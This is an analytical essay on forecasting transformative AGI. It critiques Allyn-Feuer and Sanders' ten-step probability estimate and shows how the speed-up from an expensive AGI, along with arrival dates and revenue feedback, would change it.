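If output doubles every two years, it grows 41% a year, still faster than the 30% that Todd says many large companies have sustained. At 30%, output would take about 29 years to reach 100 million. A speaker interviewed in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* suggests it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all the necessary human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable robots, but thinks such a prototype is still far off.

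The evidence therefore best supports robot production doubling every one to two years without AGI. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times as fast as past ones, but he assumes plentiful AI and robots that help build the factories. A high-cost AGI would probably speed it up much less. If it prevented enough design mistakes and parts shortages to cut the doubling time from two years to 18 months, the industry would reach 100 million robots a year in about 2042 instead of 2048, a speed-up factor of 1.3.

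## Putting the speed-up into a forecast

A forecaster who has estimated how much an expensive AGI would speed up work on algorithms, chips and robots can use that estimate in the calculation behind the 0.4% forecast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made that forecast by dividing the path to transformative AGI into ten steps and giving each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had succeeded. They then did the same for 2100.

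| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AGIs learn faster than people | 40% | Not needed |
| An AGI costs less than $25 an hour to run | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 99% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 90% |
| No derailment by AI-caused delay | 90% | 95% |
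| No derailment by war | 70% | 90% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% | 98% |
| All ten | 0.4% | 41% |

The learning step accounts for skills that take years of feedback to learn. The forecast for 2100 omits this step because an AGI invented as late as 2070 would have time to learn almost everything. "AI-caused delay" includes the possibility that an expensive superintelligence warns people to slow down.

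The later deadline multiplies the forecast by about 100. Lower running costs account for a factor of 4.7, removing the learning step for a factor of 2.5, and chips and power for a factor of 2.2. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this as evidence that their method can produce high numbers, and that the 2043 forecast is low because there is so little time. If so, anything that saves time could raise the 2043 forecast a lot.

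### What the AGI's help can change

A high-cost AGI would mainly help with running costs, robots, and chips and power. In the right-hand column below, such an AGI is assumed to exist already, and the first two steps are taken as given.

| Probabilities for running cost, robots, and chips and power | Starting from the first step | High-cost AGI already exists |
|---|---|---|
| 16%, 60%, 46% (the essay's) | 0.4% | 1.7% |
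| 50%, 60%, 46% | 1.2% | 5.2% |
| 50%, 80%, 70% | 2.5% | 11% |
| All 100% | 9% | 38% |

The essay gives a low probability that running costs will fall far enough, and raising that probability would increase its overall forecast the most. The forecast would rise from 0.4% to 2.5% if a $25 AGI were certain, compared with only 0.7% if capable robots were certain.

Even unlimited help with all three steps can't raise the forecast above 9%, because the algorithms and learning steps together have a 24% chance of success and the chance of avoiding every derailment is 38%. Someone who puts the probability of transformative AGI by 2043 at 30% must therefore disagree with the essay about more than the AGI's usefulness. But once a high-cost AGI exists, the forecast can be anywhere from 1.7% to 38%, depending on how useful it is.

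Taking the learning step as given may be too generous. An AGI could do nearly all intellectual work and still need years to become a good swimming instructor, to use one of Sanders's examples. If that step stays at 40%, the values in the right-hand column range from 0.7% to 15%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to try their own numbers and warned that it is hard to reach even 10%. Setting the robot and chip probabilities to 100% and the $25 AGI probability to 80% gives only 7%. Reaching 14% requires doubling the first five probabilities (capped at 100%) and assuming that neither people nor AI will choose to slow down. They concluded that the contest judges should lower their estimates, which ranged from about 10% to 45%. Many readers concluded instead that the method was flawed.

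### Whether the steps can be multiplied

The essay discusses a well-known failure of this kind of calculation, the election forecaster Nate Silver's 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages and multiplied those chances together. But a candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he first looked, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%.

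Allyn-Feuer and Sanders believe they avoided this mistake. Their 46% for chips and power, for example, is for a world that is already on track for transformative AGI and is building factories and power plants far faster than today. They say their estimate would be much lower without that condition.

One reader defended the method in general by pointing out that businesses often estimate sales by multiplying the share of customers who get through each stage. That works reasonably well when a business has data on every stage. Nobody has such data for AGI, so the forecaster has to imagine a world in which several unlikely things have already happened, and can easily make that world too much like the present.

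An AGI's help makes this harder, because it affects several steps at once. Suppose the help is equally likely to be strong, which makes each of the three steps 90% likely, or weak, which leaves them at 16%, 60% and 46%. The averages are 53%, 75% and 68%, and multiplying them gives 27%. The correct answer is 39%, the average of 73% (if the help is strong) and 4% (if it is weak). A forecaster using properly conditional estimates would also reach 39%. If the AGI has become cheap, its help was probably strong, so the forecaster should give robots 85% instead of 75%, and chips 85% instead of 68%.

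A critic in the online discussion raised the deeper objection that the steps can compensate for each other. Better algorithms reduce the need for chips, and a more capable AI can manage with clumsier robots. The critic compared the essay to someone who estimates the chance that the sum of five random numbers is above average by calculating the chance that all five are above average. That method gives 1 in 32, but the right answer is 1 in 2.

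Sanders replied that conditional probabilities deal with this problem, and the critic disagreed. The critic is right that a list of thresholds can miss cases where a surplus in one step makes up for a shortfall in another. But the comparison is too harsh on the essay, which does weigh algorithms against hardware when it estimates running costs.

The chip estimate doesn't seem to fully account for the condition that the AGI runs for under $25 an hour. Such an AGI can't need very much computing to run, so the highest of the essay's seven levels of wafer demand should get less weight. Removing the top two raises the average from 51% to 70%, before any allowance for electricity. Removing them completely may go too far, because an AGI that is cheap to run could still take a huge number of chips to train.

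The derailment steps also depend on the other steps. Much of the 30% risk from war concerns Taiwan, the home of TSMC. A reader argued that Taiwan would matter less if chip production had greatly expanded elsewhere, and Sanders accepted that this might make the estimate too pessimistic. But a more useful AGI could make some derailments more likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect the risk of war to rise if a country fears that a rival's AGI will destroy its export markets and military power, and they expect anxious voters to demand regulation.

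Fast progress could delay investment. In one of the essay's scenarios, an AGI advances computer science so quickly that nobody wants to spend trillions of dollars on silicon factories, and everyone waits five to ten years for a better kind of computer. This seems unlikely to stop the whole industry, since anyone who needs chips now would still buy them, but it is a real drawback of expecting rapid improvement.

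### How the arrival date changes the answer

The ten steps don't specify when the expensive AGI arrives, although several of the probabilities depend on that date. Sanders wrote that the learning step would not be an obstacle if AGI existed in 2023, but that an AGI developed in 2038 would have only about four years to learn nearly every human job. The essay also advises readers who expect transformative AGI within five or ten years to assume a substantially lower risk of derailment. Halving each of the five derailment risks raises the chance of avoiding them all from 38% to 64%.

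The effect on price is easier to calculate. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. Better hardware contributes a factor of about 1.5 and better algorithms about 3. If the cost falls fourfold each year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

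The next table applies this rate to a high-cost AGI. It also assumes that the AGI's arrival cuts the doubling time of robot production from two years to 18 months. Without that speed-up, production would reach 40 million robots a year in 2045.

| High-cost AGI arrives | $25 an hour, starting from $2,500 | $25 an hour, starting from $250,000 | 40 million robots a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2033 | 2036 | 2041 |
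| 2035 | 2038 | 2041 | 2042 |
| 2040 | 2043 | 2046 | 2044 |

The essay's deadline is the start of 2043. If AGI arrives in 2030 or 2035, it meets both the price and robot requirements by then, though with a 2035 arrival it only just meets the one for robots. If it arrives in 2040, it meets none of the requirements in time. Giving each step a single probability mixes these cases and describes none of them well.

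The dates are optimistic in some ways. The fourfold rate comes from a short period, and Genewein and colleagues note that more advanced AI might need much more computing power. They also leave robotics out of their forecasts, so nothing in their work supports the robot column.

Sanders's guess of 3% by 2053 suggests a rough way to turn saved time into probability. If extra help from the AGI brought every step forward by ten years, the 2043 forecast would rise from 0.4% to 3%. Saving five years would raise it to about 1.1%, if the probability grows by the same factor each year between 2043 and 2053. Only help beyond what Sanders expected should count, because he already included some acceleration in both figures. Saving ten years on algorithms but none on robots would not bring the whole forecast forward by ten years. Sanders described progress as an S-shaped curve that may not have turned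 upwards within 20 years, and said he was much more open-minded about 40 years.

### Models that include the feedback

Another approach is to model the feedback between AI and research directly, and calculate the speed-up instead of assuming it.

Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model was an early formal example, as Cunningham and colleagues note. Its central quantity is *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. As effective compute grows, AI can do more cognitive tasks, including research on algorithms and chips, which makes effective compute grow faster. The model's final milestone is AI that can do all cognitive work, so a shortage of robots does not delay that milestone.

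Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the same feedback across the whole economy. Investment buys effective compute, which automates tasks, and the resulting growth pays for more investment. The model allows for frictions in investment, limits on energy and the heat that computers release into the environment, all of which could slow the loop. It also includes bottlenecks that appear when productivity rises faster in some parts of the economy than in others. Physical jobs that robots can't yet do would be one such bottleneck. Users can run their own scenarios online.

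The model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, mainly covers AI research. It takes the supply of computing power as an input, and its feedback loop comes from AI that writes code and helps choose experiments. This makes the model useful for estimating when algorithms will improve, but the loop doesn't include faster chip factories or robots.

These models handle dependence better than a list of ten steps, because one change, such as a better algorithm, affects everything that uses it. But their smooth growth can hide delays. If investment buys computing power immediately, the model leaves out the three to five years it takes to build a chip factory. A forecaster using such a model for chips or robots should add any such delays that are missing.

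Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are sceptical of strong feedback because history has few examples of it. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that powered them, yet British output per person never grew by more than 1% a year in the 1700s. Software for designing chips did not produce a visible jump in the number of transistors per chip. Chip-design software is the better comparison, since it took over part of the research. But engineers still had to do the rest, and an AGI would leave them much less to do.

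### When revenue enlarges the budget

The worked examples so far use a fixed budget, but a company with a better AI can usually sell more of it and buy more chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade. Together with better hardware and algorithms, this makes effective compute grow about tenfold a year. A forecast with a fixed budget leaves out the growth in spending, which alone would multiply computing by nearly 10,000 over ten years.

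Cunningham and colleagues add this money to their model of AI progress. Better AI raises income, which pays for computing power to train new models and do research. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if, roughly, each point gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index leads to more than one further point when the effects of all the feedback loops are added together.

They have not estimated the full condition, but some of their figures allow a rough attempt. AI companies' revenue has about tripled each year, while the best models have gained about 14 points a year. That is roughly 8% more revenue per point. If budgets grow as fast as revenue and computing takes two-thirds of research spending, one extra point has these effects:

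| Loop | What one point leads to | Further points |
|---|---|---|
| AI does research | 9% more research effort | 0.6 |
| Revenue pays for training | 8% more training compute | 0.5 |
| Revenue pays for research computing | 5% more research effort | 0.3 |
| Total | | 1.4 |

AI's direct contribution to research is below 1, but the total is well above 1. Even if a point raised the budget by only 4%, the total would be about 1. On these numbers, a laboratory whose budget grows with its revenue could enter a self-sustaining acceleration when one with a fixed budget could not.

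That conclusion is fragile, mainly because the calculation attributes all revenue growth to better models. Some of that growth came from customers discovering AI or learning to use it, and would have happened without new models. Investors also fund most of the laboratories' spending, so budgets depend more on expectations than on current sales, and can grow before the revenue arrives or collapse while it is still growing.

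In the calculation, a laboratory can also buy more chips without pushing up their price. This is reasonable for one company but not for the whole industry, because all the laboratories bid for chips from the same factories. If chipmaking capacity grows by only 25% a year, much of the extra money will go into higher prices. The loops also take time, which is why Cunningham and colleagues left them out of their main calculation.

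The financial loop still looks tiny for the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three. If models keep gaining 14 points a year, that is a rise in output of about 0.02% per point, compared with 8% for AI companies' revenue. Faster growth in the wider economy is therefore unlikely to fund much extra computing soon.

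An expensive AGI might bring in little revenue. At $2,500 an hour it would have few customers, so the money for more chips would have to come from cheaper models, investors or governments. Politics can restrict the budget too. According to The Economist, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led to at least 20 American data-centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

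### What current forecasts count as AGI

Published forecasts can look further apart than they are because they are often about different events. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance of an AI that can autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2025 METR survey on whether effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) gave it 8%. Neither event requires a robot or an AI that costs less than a person.

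The AI Futures Project forecasts milestones in AI research, such as an AI that could replace all the programmers at a leading laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel of experts, defines AGI much more broadly, but its definition covers mainly non-physical work. Either milestone could arrive years before transformative AGI as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders define it.

The ten steps give a rough idea of how much these differences matter. Each row below drops requirements from the essay's definition and keeps the essay's other probabilities.

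| Requirements dropped | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Robots | 0.7% |
| Robots, and faster learning than people | 1.7% |
| A price below $25 an hour | 2.5% |
| Price, robots, and mass production of chips and power | 9% |

Physical work explains part of the gap, especially if most of the skills an AGI would learn slowly are physical. But by the essay's numbers, the price requirement matters more than robots or learning. When comparing two forecasts, it therefore helps to check whether each requires the AI to be cheap, as well as whether it requires the AI to have a body.

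Differences in definition don't fully explain the gap between the estimates. The contest judges used the same definition as the essay, or a similar one, and their lowest estimate was still about 25 times as high as the essay's.

### How to revise a forecast

1. Write down the event, including the price, whether physical work counts, and whether the AI must already be in wide use.
2. Choose several possible arrival dates for a high-cost AGI and give each a probability. Include the chance that it doesn't arrive before the deadline.
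3. For each date, estimate when the price, the robots and the chips would be ready without the AGI's help. Allow for the fall in prices that would happen anyway.
4. Apply the speed-up for each field from the date the AGI arrives, and only to the work that remains. Use the budget the AGI's owner would really have, including any growth in revenue.
5. Turn the dates into probabilities, each on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded. If the AGI has already helped more than expected with one step, raise the next.
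6. Adjust the risk of derailment to the time that is left, then multiply within each row and add up the rows.
7. Repeat the calculation without the AGI's help. The difference is what the speed-up adds to the forecast.

The numbers below are invented to show the method. They give a 25% chance that no high-cost AGI arrives before 2043. The columns for the three steps show the chance that price, robots and chips are all ready in time.

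| AGI arrives | Probability | Three steps, with help | Three steps, without help | No derailment | Adds to forecast, with help | Adds to forecast, without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 30% | 37% | 21% | 64% | 7.1% | 4.0% |
| 2035 | 30% | 18% | 12% | 50% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 2040 | 15% | 2% | 2% | 38% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Total | 75% | | | | 9.9% | 5.9% |

In this example, the AGI's help raises the forecast from about 6% to 10%. Moving ten percentage points of the arrival probability from 2035 to 2030 would add another 1.5 points, and moving ten from 2030 to 2040 would subtract 2.3. An AGI that arrives in 2040 has almost no time to help, however good it is, so a forecaster who is unsure about both the arrival date and the speed-up should vary them together.
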